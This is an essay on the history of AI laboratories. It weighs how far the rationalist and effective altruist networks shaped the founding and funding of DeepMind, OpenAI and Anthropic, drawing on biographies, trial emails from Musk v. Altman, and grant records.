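Davis's argument explains a good deal about how the community grew, but it fits the founders less well. Legg had formed his view by 2001, years before the Sequences, and got it from one of the Kurzweil books that Davis says did not catch on. Amodei was talking excitedly about Kurzweil in 2007. Davis also points out that Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Summit brand in 2012 and that people have heard nothing of the Summit since, but conferences close for many reasons. His argument better fits the people who joined later, as donors or staff, once there was a community to join.

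Vassar gave Metz a less flattering explanation in October 2025. He said Kurzweil had made claims that sounded absurd and turned out true, while Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster without a similar record of correct predictions. Vassar speculated that prophecies of doom are rewarded more than accuracy. Both explanations concern Yudkowsky's fame in 2025, which is a poor guide to who persuaded whom in 2001.

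### How much the goal owed to the movement

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence from the start. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates to 31 August 1955. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* quotes their premise that intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Wang says mainstream researchers drifted towards narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general intelligence had proved so hard. He says calls to return to it came from both inside and outside the mainstream between 2004 and 2007, some of them from eminent researchers. Wang has spent his career on AGI, which may incline him to see a revival, but if he is right that mainstream researchers joined these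 calls, the revival did not depend on futurists.

Several people who later shaped the field, including Hassabis, also had ambitions of their own. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, told an interviewer in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of his search engine. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-directed the Swiss institute where Legg took his doctorate, has said that since his teens he has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. Mallaby has a general explanation for such people that does not require a movement. According to the summary in UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he thinks scientists find invention "sweet", a line that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton borrowed from Robert Oppenheimer, and cannot resist the chance to build something.

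Curiosity does not explain the timing. Thinking machines were just as interesting in 1985, when most researchers worked on something else. Hinton wanted to understand intelligence but did not expect anyone to build it soon. According to TIME, he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought Legg "pretty crazy" for predicting human-level AI by 2028, and changed their minds only in 2023. Legg has said that around 2010 the subject was "eye-rolling territory" among researchers. He used to raise it in job interviews at DeepMind to see how applicants reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". His account makes him look brave for ignoring them, so he may exaggerate a little, but it is supported by the separate conferences and by how late Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

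The few places where people took AGI seriously as a near prospect were therefore important, and the Singularity movement provided many of them. Wood's (2009) *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* describes a talk that Legg gave to 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group, a year before DeepMind started. The talk ended with a scenario for the early 2020s. The Lecture List's announcement for it, *Machine super intelligence*, included the question of what had happened to AI's "original goal" of an intelligent machine. Legg was telling a futurist audience about the ambition of 1955, and it is hard to assign him to just one of the two traditions.

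The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as a single bundle of ideologies behind the race to build AGI. Torres describes these ideologies as "driving current efforts to build a Digital God". Adam Becker, a science writer, argues something similar in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Farrell, who reviewed the book, says Becker traces the visions of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky back to the science fiction of the 1930s to 1960s, and finds in them an "ideology of technological salvation" that now dominates debate about AI. Farrell also notes that the book contains little about machine learning as a working technology. It can show where AI leaders got their hopes, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they would have built the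 same systems without those hopes.

Shared vocabulary does not prove influence. For example, Gubrud and Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" independently, five years apart. The example is imperfect, because Gubrud was writing for a nanotechnology conference on the edge of the same futurist community. A label that covers seven movements makes influence even harder to establish, because almost anyone who talked about AGI before 2010 fits under one of them, including people who disagreed about whether to build it.

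The critics' better evidence is testimony about particular books and meetings. Legg named Kurzweil as the source of his forecast. Amodei's friend remembers the evening in 2007, but Legg says he had known Amodei since "2005 or something" and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety, so the book may have strengthened an interest Amodei already had. On the narrow reading of "rationalist", this evidence suggests the community played a small part in creating the goal, mainly through one talk at a company that was already pursuing it. The absence of the whole Singularity movement could have made a bigger difference. Hassabis would probably still have wanted to build AGI, but he would have had to find another partner who believed in 2010 that it could be done by 2028, and few people did.

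## The founding and funding of DeepMind

Hassabis found his co-founder Legg at University College London, where both were researchers at the Gatsby unit, which studies the brain mathematically. Hassabis had finished a doctorate on memory and imagination at the university in 2009. Legg seems not to have been his first choice. According to the Substack *Book Review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis turned to Legg because his university friend David Silver was still upset about Elixir, a games studio Hassabis had run and where Silver had been a programmer. Elixir had promised a political simulation with hundreds of computer-run characters, each with a personality, but it delivered a cut-down version years late and soon closed. The third founder, Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and cared more about practical uses of technology, such as better pagers for nurses.

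According to Cade Metz's history of deep learning, *Genius Makers* (2021), Hassabis proposed starting a company because investors could pay for far more computing power than research grants would. Mallaby told Ferriss (2026) in an interview that Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university but had to found a company because he couldn't do it there. Thiel told Mallaby that missionary entrepreneurs tend to have one company in them, and that for Hassabis it was a company to build AGI.

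### The Singularity Summit of 2010

In 2010, Hassabis told a few venture capitalists that his business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to "solve everything else", and they were "quite confused", according to McDowell's (2026) report of a conversation at Stanford. Legg told Metz that the founders needed an investor crazy enough to fund an AGI company and rich enough not to worry about a few million. The investor also had to enjoy going against expert opinion, because any professor he consulted would tell him to stay away.

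Thiel, already a donor to the Singularity Institute, fitted this description. In a talk at the institute's 2009 Summit, he said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long, because he thought the economy needed new technology. The institute, though worried about AGI, had thus put DeepMind's founders in touch with an investor who wanted it sooner.

Legg and Hassabis went to the 2010 Summit to meet Thiel. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis, then 34, gave his talk in August in a conference hall on San Francisco Bay, and Thiel held a party at his house for the speakers. Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel there. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a keen chess player, so he began by talking about chess instead of the company. He suggested that the game works so well because the knight and the bishop are worth about the same but move in completely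 different ways. Thiel invited the two men back the next day, and they made their pitch.

The three main books on these events credit different people. Metz attributes the meeting with Thiel largely to Hassabis's preparation. Mallaby writes that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey's *The Optimist* begins ten years earlier, when Legg heard Yudkowsky speak at Webmind, which makes the introduction look more like a favour to an old acquaintance. The versions are compatible, but they all depend on what a few participants remembered years later, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

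Thiel's side invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the roughly £2 million that DeepMind raised at the start. In the Ferriss interview, Mallaby puts the investment at $2 million for half of a company valued at $4 million, but he may have been rounding.

DeepMind was incorporated after the Summit, on 23 September 2010, under the name Friars 2022 Limited, according to the *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* from Companies House, Britain's official company register. It became DeepMind Technologies on 15 November, and Companies House received the papers appointing Hassabis as a director and Suleyman as secretary on 8 December. These dates fit the story that the founders flew to San Francisco with a plan but no company. They don't show what the founders would have done if Thiel had refused, since setting up a company takes very little time.

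### Later investors and the sale to Google

Thiel was interested but kept his distance, according to Mallaby. Luke Nosek, a PayPal veteran and partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was more enthusiastic. He had earlier pushed the firm to invest heavily in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was looking for another founder like Musk. When Hassabis insisted on staying in London, which the other partners thought far too remote, Nosek offered to fly over for board meetings. Mallaby credits him with getting the investment approved.

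Founders Fund's support weakened as the sums grew. Other partners asked what the product would be, which exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would change every product. Nosek promised that the firm would lead the third round, but at the last minute it declined to lead and only contributed. LessWrong's *Book Review* of the same biography adds that by late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the complaint about being mainstream bizarre for 2012.

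Tallinn invested after Thiel, and has called the statement that the two of them funded DeepMind "moderately misleading" because he took no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the prices reported for the sale, that stake would have been worth between $4 million and $6.5 million.

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 through Founders Fund. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk said that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth, and Hassabis added AI to the list of possible disasters. Musk then invested $5 million, partly to monitor the company. Two other known backers were Horizons Ventures, Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's firm, and Scott Banister, an entrepreneur and early PayPal board member.

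| Investor | Round | Amount or stake | How the investor was connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel and Founders Fund | First, with more money later | £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) at first | Yudkowsky's introduction |
| Tallinn's fund | Second and third | About 1% by the sale | Donor to the rationalists |
| Musk | After the first | $5 million | Founders Fund |
| Horizons Ventures | Unclear | Unclear | No known link to the network |
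| Banister | Unclear | Unclear | Early PayPal circle |

By 2013 DeepMind needed much more money because rivals had begun to bid up the salaries of AI researchers. Hassabis was spending half his time trying to raise funds in California, and he hated it. According to the Substack reviewer, Musk boasted about his small stake to Larry Page, which brought the company to Google's attention. The LessWrong review more cautiously calls Musk's part "possibly important". *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Musk and Page were friends, and that Page was still a guest at Musk's birthday party in July 2015.

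Musk tried to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could credibly promise enough computing power, and it agreed to set up a board to oversee safety and ethics. It confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million, and Mallaby uses the higher figure.

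Mallaby estimates that Google then spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over ten years, more than four thousand times Thiel's first investment. Hassabis led the laboratory until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

### Did DeepMind need the introduction?

The New York Times profile of Yudkowsky that DT Next reprinted says that Google "owes some of its AI success" to him because he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. By itself, the introduction looks easy to replace. Hassabis had come to America to find Thiel, was a speaker at the conference and a guest in Thiel's house, and had prepared a line about chess. Without Yudkowsky there, he would probably have approached Thiel himself or asked someone else at the party to introduce him.

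But the party was for speakers at the Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran and Thiel helped pay for. Without the institute there would have been no Summit, and the founders would have had to reach Thiel some other way. He might also have been less receptive, because he would have had fewer years of contact with people who took AGI seriously. So Yudkowsky deserves more credit under the narrow reading of "rationalist" than he would for his few words at the party alone, because that reading also includes his institute.

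Even then, the meeting only gave DeepMind a chance to pitch. If Mallaby is right about Nosek, the money depended on a venture capitalist whose enthusiasm for ambitious founders had already led him to SpaceX, and who was looking for such people in 2010 regardless of the Singularity Institute. He might have found Hassabis by another route, though a neuroscientist in London with no product was not an obvious candidate.

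### Other investors

It is unclear who else would have funded DeepMind. Hassabis remembers venture capitalists being confused, but the public accounts do not list the firms he approached or show how close any came to investing. Companies House lists a British director, David Gammon, from February to December 2011, so the company had some local help in its first year, though the register does not show whether he invested.

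The later investors are poor candidates for replacing Thiel. Musk came through Founders Fund, Tallinn belonged to the network, and Banister knew Thiel's circle from PayPal. Only Horizons Ventures remains, and its willingness to back a company that already had a famous investor is weak evidence that it would have invested first.

Founders Fund also differed from most venture firms, where partners vote and a few doubters can block a proposal. Thiel thought voting produced a portfolio of middling companies that nobody objected to, so he let individual partners follow their convictions. DeepMind had one passionate supporter and several sceptics, so a firm that voted would quite likely have turned it down. This is the best evidence that the money was hard to replace in 2010.

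DeepMind's early funding became easier to replace within a few years. In late 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto, beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin, and large companies started competing for people who understood the method. According to Metz, Google paid $44 million in 2013 for a company that consisted of Hinton and two students. If DeepMind had failed to find a backer in August 2010, it could therefore have tried again in a far better market in early 2013, which suggests a delay of at most about two and a half years.

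That limit is not firm. DeepMind struggled to raise money in 2013 even with Thiel's backing and a team in place, and investors may have been more interested in neural networks for photographs and speech than in AGI. A company starting then would also have had to compete with Google and Facebook to hire. But the first round was only £2 million, which a few wealthy individuals could have put together in 2011 or 2012 if Hassabis had kept asking.

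### Hassabis without Legg

Hassabis would very likely have kept asking. Mallaby says he had been determined to build a powerful AI since he was about 17. In his late teens Hassabis read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and concluded from it that a computer could one day do whatever a brain can. When Ferriss asked whether DeepMind would exist if Hassabis had never read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity, Mallaby replied that "he would've done AI anyway", since Hassabis read it at around 30. Mallaby had long access to Hassabis, and successful founders tend to remember their lives as leading up to the company, so this account may overstate his early determination. Still, Hassabis had already started one ambitious firm, which failed, and he was planning another.

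It is less clear that the other firm would have been the same one. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Legg was his way into it, so without Legg he would have lacked both a co-founder and a route to the Summit. He might have waited for Silver, who later joined DeepMind and helped its programs master Atari games, or returned to video games, or stayed in neuroscience until AI research caught up with him. Any of these would have meant a later start, and staying in neuroscience might have meant never starting a company.

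Legg was only partly a product of the network, since he was working on AGI before he heard Yudkowsky. Without the rationalists, he would still have been at University College London. He and Hassabis would probably still have met and agreed on the goal, but had more trouble funding it.

### Google without DeepMind

Google did not need DeepMind to work on neural networks. Its own group, Google Brain, started in 2011, before Page had reason to consider buying DeepMind, and Google also employed Hinton by the time of the sale. Musk and Facebook were bidding too, so DeepMind would have found a rich owner in 2014 even without Google's interest.

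Those bids were for a team that Thiel's money had already helped to assemble. Google Brain worked mostly on recognising speech and images, while DeepMind combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari games this way. Google had little reason to seek out Silver, Legg and Hassabis individually before they had done this work together, and if it had hired them, a manager might not have let them spend years on games. Another group might have combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, though probably later.

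Without the network, DeepMind would perhaps have started six months to two years later, with a modest chance that it would never have started. The evidence that the network helped is about as good as this subject offers, because the people, date, place and sum of money are known. The evidence for the length of the delay is much weaker, and the estimate rests mainly on a guess about what a persistent founder would have done after more refusals.

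Only part of that delay would have carried over to the most capable AI systems of the 2020s. DeepMind became known for AI that played games, and it made language models a major focus only later. Other researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The investment may have had its largest effect through Musk. Founders Fund brought him into the company, he tried and failed to buy it, and in 2015 he helped start a rival, OpenAI.

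## The founding and funding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is better documented than DeepMind's because Musk sued the company in 2024, and the case, *Musk v. Altman*, made many of the founders' private emails and messages public. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the nonprofit he had funded. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, so no court has decided whose account of the founding is true.

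### The Puerto Rico conference

Musk's first large gift to AI safety went to research grants. In January 2015 he attended a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, held by the Future of Life Institute, which was founded the year before to steer powerful technologies away from disaster. Tallinn helped pay for the conference, and all three founders of DeepMind sat on its organising committee. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn as speakers in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky on the panel. Sutskever also attended, as did Paul Christiano, a doctoral student who later worked at OpenAI. The biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* include one of Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy.

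The evidence that OpenAI began at the conference is weak. The organisers kept the press out and barred attendees from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of what Musk said or whether he talked to Sutskever. Neither Altman nor Brockman is in the group photograph. Musk was also worried about AI before he arrived, since he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it.

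Within two weeks of the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, reported that most of it was for technical research (CSER, 2015). Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, described the aim as keeping AI "beneficial to humanity". Grants like these fund safety work regardless of who builds the AI, but by December Musk was backing a laboratory that intended to build it.

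### Altman's email

Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and had blogged about the dangers of machine intelligence earlier that year, made the case for a laboratory in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong, opens with this exchange.

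Altman went from the danger of AI to the case for building it in a few lines. He reasoned that if nobody can stop AI, refusing to build it achieves nothing, and people can only influence who builds it. He did not consider timing, and in effect assumed that Google would build it just as soon without him. Even if AI was inevitable, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2045, and anyone who feared it had good reason to want the extra years. A new laboratory that tried to beat Google might bring AI sooner through its own discoveries, and sooner still by making Google hurry.

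He also assumed that the new laboratory would be safer than Google's. His plan of 24 June gave it the mission to "create the first general AI" and made safety "a first-class requirement", but did not explain what would happen if being first conflicted with being safe. He still wanted some restraint, and in the same email he mentioned a letter on regulation, which he planned to release after getting the laboratory going.

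Altman proposed that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, so Altman was considering effective altruism's largest funder for a governing role almost two years before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz's inclusion may mean little, since he, Gates and Omidyar were all billionaires known for philanthropy, and none of them joined OpenAI's first board.

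### Recruitment and launch

Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, was sending out job offers by November. Researchers would get $175,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. Musk worried that announcing $100 million in funding would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give.

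On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". He suggested raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever, whom Google was trying to keep, had given "a solid yes", and Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement went out that afternoon, and the next day the founding team's salaries rose by $100,000 each.

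Some of them could still have earned far more elsewhere. Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founders, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. The mission or the colleagues must have attracted people like him, but the mission OpenAI advertised was hardly a rationalist one. Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman swapped drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Both drafts talked about benefiting humanity without needing to make a profit and about keeping AI from being concentrated in a few hands, and neither mentioned extinction. Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, so presumably he and Altman wrote what they thought researchers wanted to hear.

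Most of OpenAI's first researchers came from universities and company laboratories. Sutskever, for example, had joined Google with Hinton in 2013. Without the AI safety network, these people would still have been in the field, many of them at Google or Facebook, so at first OpenAI mostly moved researchers from one employer to another. It added to the total effort only if they got more done at OpenAI, or if their departure made their old employers spend more.

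### Why the founders did it

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He dated the remark to a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. The quarrel may well explain why Musk agreed to Altman's proposal, but Altman already wanted to beat Google and had no feud with Page. Musk also had a legal reason to stress his unselfish motives, because his case depended on OpenAI having been a charity from the start.

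His private emails are better evidence, since he wrote them years before the lawsuit. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes one from November 2015 in which Musk explains why he will make time for the project. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". In the same exchange he suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Three months later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

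The fear of AI and the fear of Google are hard to separate in these messages, but they lead to different actions. Someone afraid only of AI could have kept funding safety researchers, as Musk had in January, while someone afraid only of Google's power could have started an ordinary competitor. Starting a nonprofit that races to build AGI takes both fears and a belief that AGI might come fairly soon. The network contributed a lot to that belief, and it had helped create DeepMind, the company that frightened Musk most.

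The founders' ambitions became more visible in 2017, when they discussed turning OpenAI into a business and who would control it. One proposed division of the shares gave Musk 51.2%. He wanted to appoint four directors and to have control at the start, though he said this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become the dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Since the people best placed to know Altman's motives were unsure of them, it would be rash to be confident about them now.

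At least once, someone close to the founders proposed slowing AI down instead. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving the board, his adviser Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis, calling it "the only nonnegotiable net good action I can see". Musk doubted he could do so meaningfully. He put his efforts into AI at Tesla, his car company, hoping it would "keep Google honest".

### Scott Alexander's objection

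Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI was announced. A trial exhibit identifies Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as the person who emailed the post to Musk on 2 January 2016 with a warning that giving AI away could be "actually very dangerous". Hassabis was using a rationalist's essay against a rival that rationalist ideas had helped to inspire. He had an obvious interest in opposing OpenAI, but his objection could still be right.

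Sutskever summarised the argument for his colleagues within the hour. If AI improves very quickly once it reaches a certain level, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware use OpenAI's work to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever more or less agreed, writing that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup."

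Within a month of the launch, the founders privately accepted much of the main rationalist criticism of their plan. They went ahead anyway, though the criticism changed how long they expected to keep publishing. Sutskever understood Alexander to be objecting to giving AI away, so OpenAI could have met that objection by becoming secretive and still sped AI up. Alexander's essay is nonetheless evidence against treating OpenAI as the rationalists' own project, because he was a prominent rationalist and attacked its strategy almost as soon as he heard of it.

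### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

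Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and advanced the state of the art. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for "high-quality basic research" and for work on alignment and future policy problems.

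This is a reasonable argument for seeking influence, but it made being at the frontier a qualification for safety funding. It also gave the funder a reason to want OpenAI to stay there, because a board seat at a laboratory that had fallen behind would bring little influence. Open Philanthropy's questions for later reviews included whether OpenAI was still among the leaders.

Dario Amodei and Christiano, by then both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They make it harder to treat its high opinion of OpenAI as an outsider's judgment, though they do not show that the grant was a mistake.

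Within weeks, the rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman objected to the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else for the board seat, most obviously approval, since a leading funder of AI safety was vouching for it as a safety project. If he was right, the grant could have sped up OpenAI's work even if the money made little difference, because people who worried about AI would have felt better about working there.

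### How much the money mattered

Hoffman's argument starts from the possibility that $30 million was an insignificant sum to OpenAI. The lawsuit has made this much less plausible than it seemed in 2017, when the public knew only of the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI (2025) told the court, citing its tax filings, that it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Musk once said he had given about $100 million, but OpenAI (2024) said he had given less than $45 million, and the figure at the trial was about $38 million.

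| Source | Amount | Share of donations, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | About $38 million | More than a quarter |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | A little under a quarter |
| All other donors | About $65 million | About half |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | None, since this was an investment |

Open Philanthropy was thus one of OpenAI's largest donors in its nonprofit years. Microsoft's investment was 33 times the size of the grant, and including it with the donations reduces the grant's share to below 3%. Microsoft had also been helping for longer than the table suggests. In September 2016, six months before the grant, it agreed to sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than the whole grant.

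When Open Philanthropy made the grant, OpenAI did not look short of money. Musk had agreed in February 2016 to give $20 million a year for three years, and Altman and others were to add $15 million a year. In August 2017, Musk withheld his quarterly $5 million during the fight over control. Altman testified that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring" and that it raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, a post from The Verge's trial coverage. The post also lists Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, among the major donors.

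At that point $10 million a year was a lot. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. One instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of the total. So the money probably sped up some of OpenAI's research in 2017 and 2018, more than Open Philanthropy could have foreseen when it signed.

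It is less clear that the grant sped up OpenAI in the long run. The founders already believed in 2017 that donations would never be enough. Musk told Altman in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Without the grant, OpenAI might have collapsed, or it might have turned to investors a year earlier and grown faster. Zilis reported to Musk in September 2017 that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to become a for-profit company and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. If this third-hand account is true, Open Philanthropy was using its influence to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which could not raise billions, and success would have slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary anyway and announced it in March 2019.

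Defenders of the grant have since said that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. That is plausible, but one director's influence is hard to show because boards rarely record what they would have decided without that director.

### Staff from the network

Brockman had taken part in a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, so at least one founder knew the community's ideas before anybody proposed OpenAI. This is weaker evidence of the community's influence than it sounds, because many programmers read LessWrong in those years without changing what they worked on. Brockman also wanted the launch announcement he drafted to have the "neutral" tone of a group that would work with everyone.

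Amodei and Christiano are the clearest cases of people from the AI safety network who did important work at OpenAI. Others followed, helped by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice charity that recommended jobs there. Unlike hiring a researcher away from Google, such advice can bring a laboratory people who would otherwise have gone into another field. But no public count separates these recruits from the rest of OpenAI's staff, which Sutskever put at 55 in July 2017. In a company that small, a few of them could have mattered a great deal, depending on what they worked on.

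### Would OpenAI have started without the network?

The grant came fifteen months after OpenAI's launch, so it has no bearing on whether OpenAI would have existed. Musk's absence would have mattered most. In February 2023 Altman texted him, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", according to Fortune (2026). Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so he had reason to flatter him. But at the trial, when he had reason to play down Musk's role, Altman still called him a "critical contributor", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The emails support Altman's account. Musk promised the most money, brought some of the fame, and offered to telephone any wavering recruit.

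The rationalist community influenced OpenAI's founding indirectly. Nobody from the community arranged an introduction, as Yudkowsky had for DeepMind. But Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which owed a good deal to Yudkowsky, and Altman later credited Yudkowsky himself. More importantly, OpenAI was a reaction to DeepMind. If DeepMind had started in 2012 instead of 2010, Google might not have owned it by 2015, and Altman would have had no such opponent to point to in his email.

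OpenAI probably would not have started in 2015 without the rationalist network, even if "rationalist" is defined narrowly enough to exclude Musk and Bostrom. Without that narrow group, a delay of a year or two seems about right. A wider definition also includes the people who taught Musk and Altman to fear AI, and Thiel, who was among the donors named at the launch. Without this wider group, there is a fair chance, perhaps one in three, that nobody would have founded a laboratory like OpenAI before large companies began pursuing AGI themselves. These estimates are guesses, and someone who thinks Altman would have gone into AI anyway could reasonably halve them.

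That view has some merit. Deep learning was succeeding, rich people in California were looking for large projects, and Altman and Brockman were both ambitious. Sutskever had his own reasons to believe in AGI. He told Musk in July 2017 that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had needed only modern hardware, and he thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of it. He could have reached that conclusion from his own experiments, without reading Yudkowsky, and he could have acted on it at Google. It is less clear whether Google would have let him spend the money, and most of OpenAI's effect on when advanced AI arrives depends on that.

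## The founders, early staff and backers of Anthropic

Anthropic grew out of a quarrel at OpenAI. Around the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, many of whom had worked on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that summer. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that the founders disagreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity.

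Hao writes elsewhere in the book that the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over the development of AI. The group chose to build a competitor rather than leave for universities or safety charities, and they thought they had to do it at once. One of them told Hao that they were "on a clock". Their research at OpenAI had shown how steadily models improve with size, which implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising and that a company that started late might never catch up.

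### The seven founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, lists seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Some accounts add Benjamin Mann, another former OpenAI researcher. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. Dario Amodei's connections alone therefore can't represent those of the whole group.

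Of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei had the strongest ties to effective altruism. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009 and which commits signers to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He wrote a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and he later advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. By any ordinary standard that made him an effective altruist, and he joined early, when the movement focused mostly on poverty.

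Kaplan, a physicist, has been Amodei's friend since they were doctoral students. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that he recalled the two of them driving to an event for holders of an academic fellowship and discussing the idea of "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That idea is close to a definition of effective altruism, but the conversation shows only that Kaplan found it interesting, and he has no documented membership in the movement.

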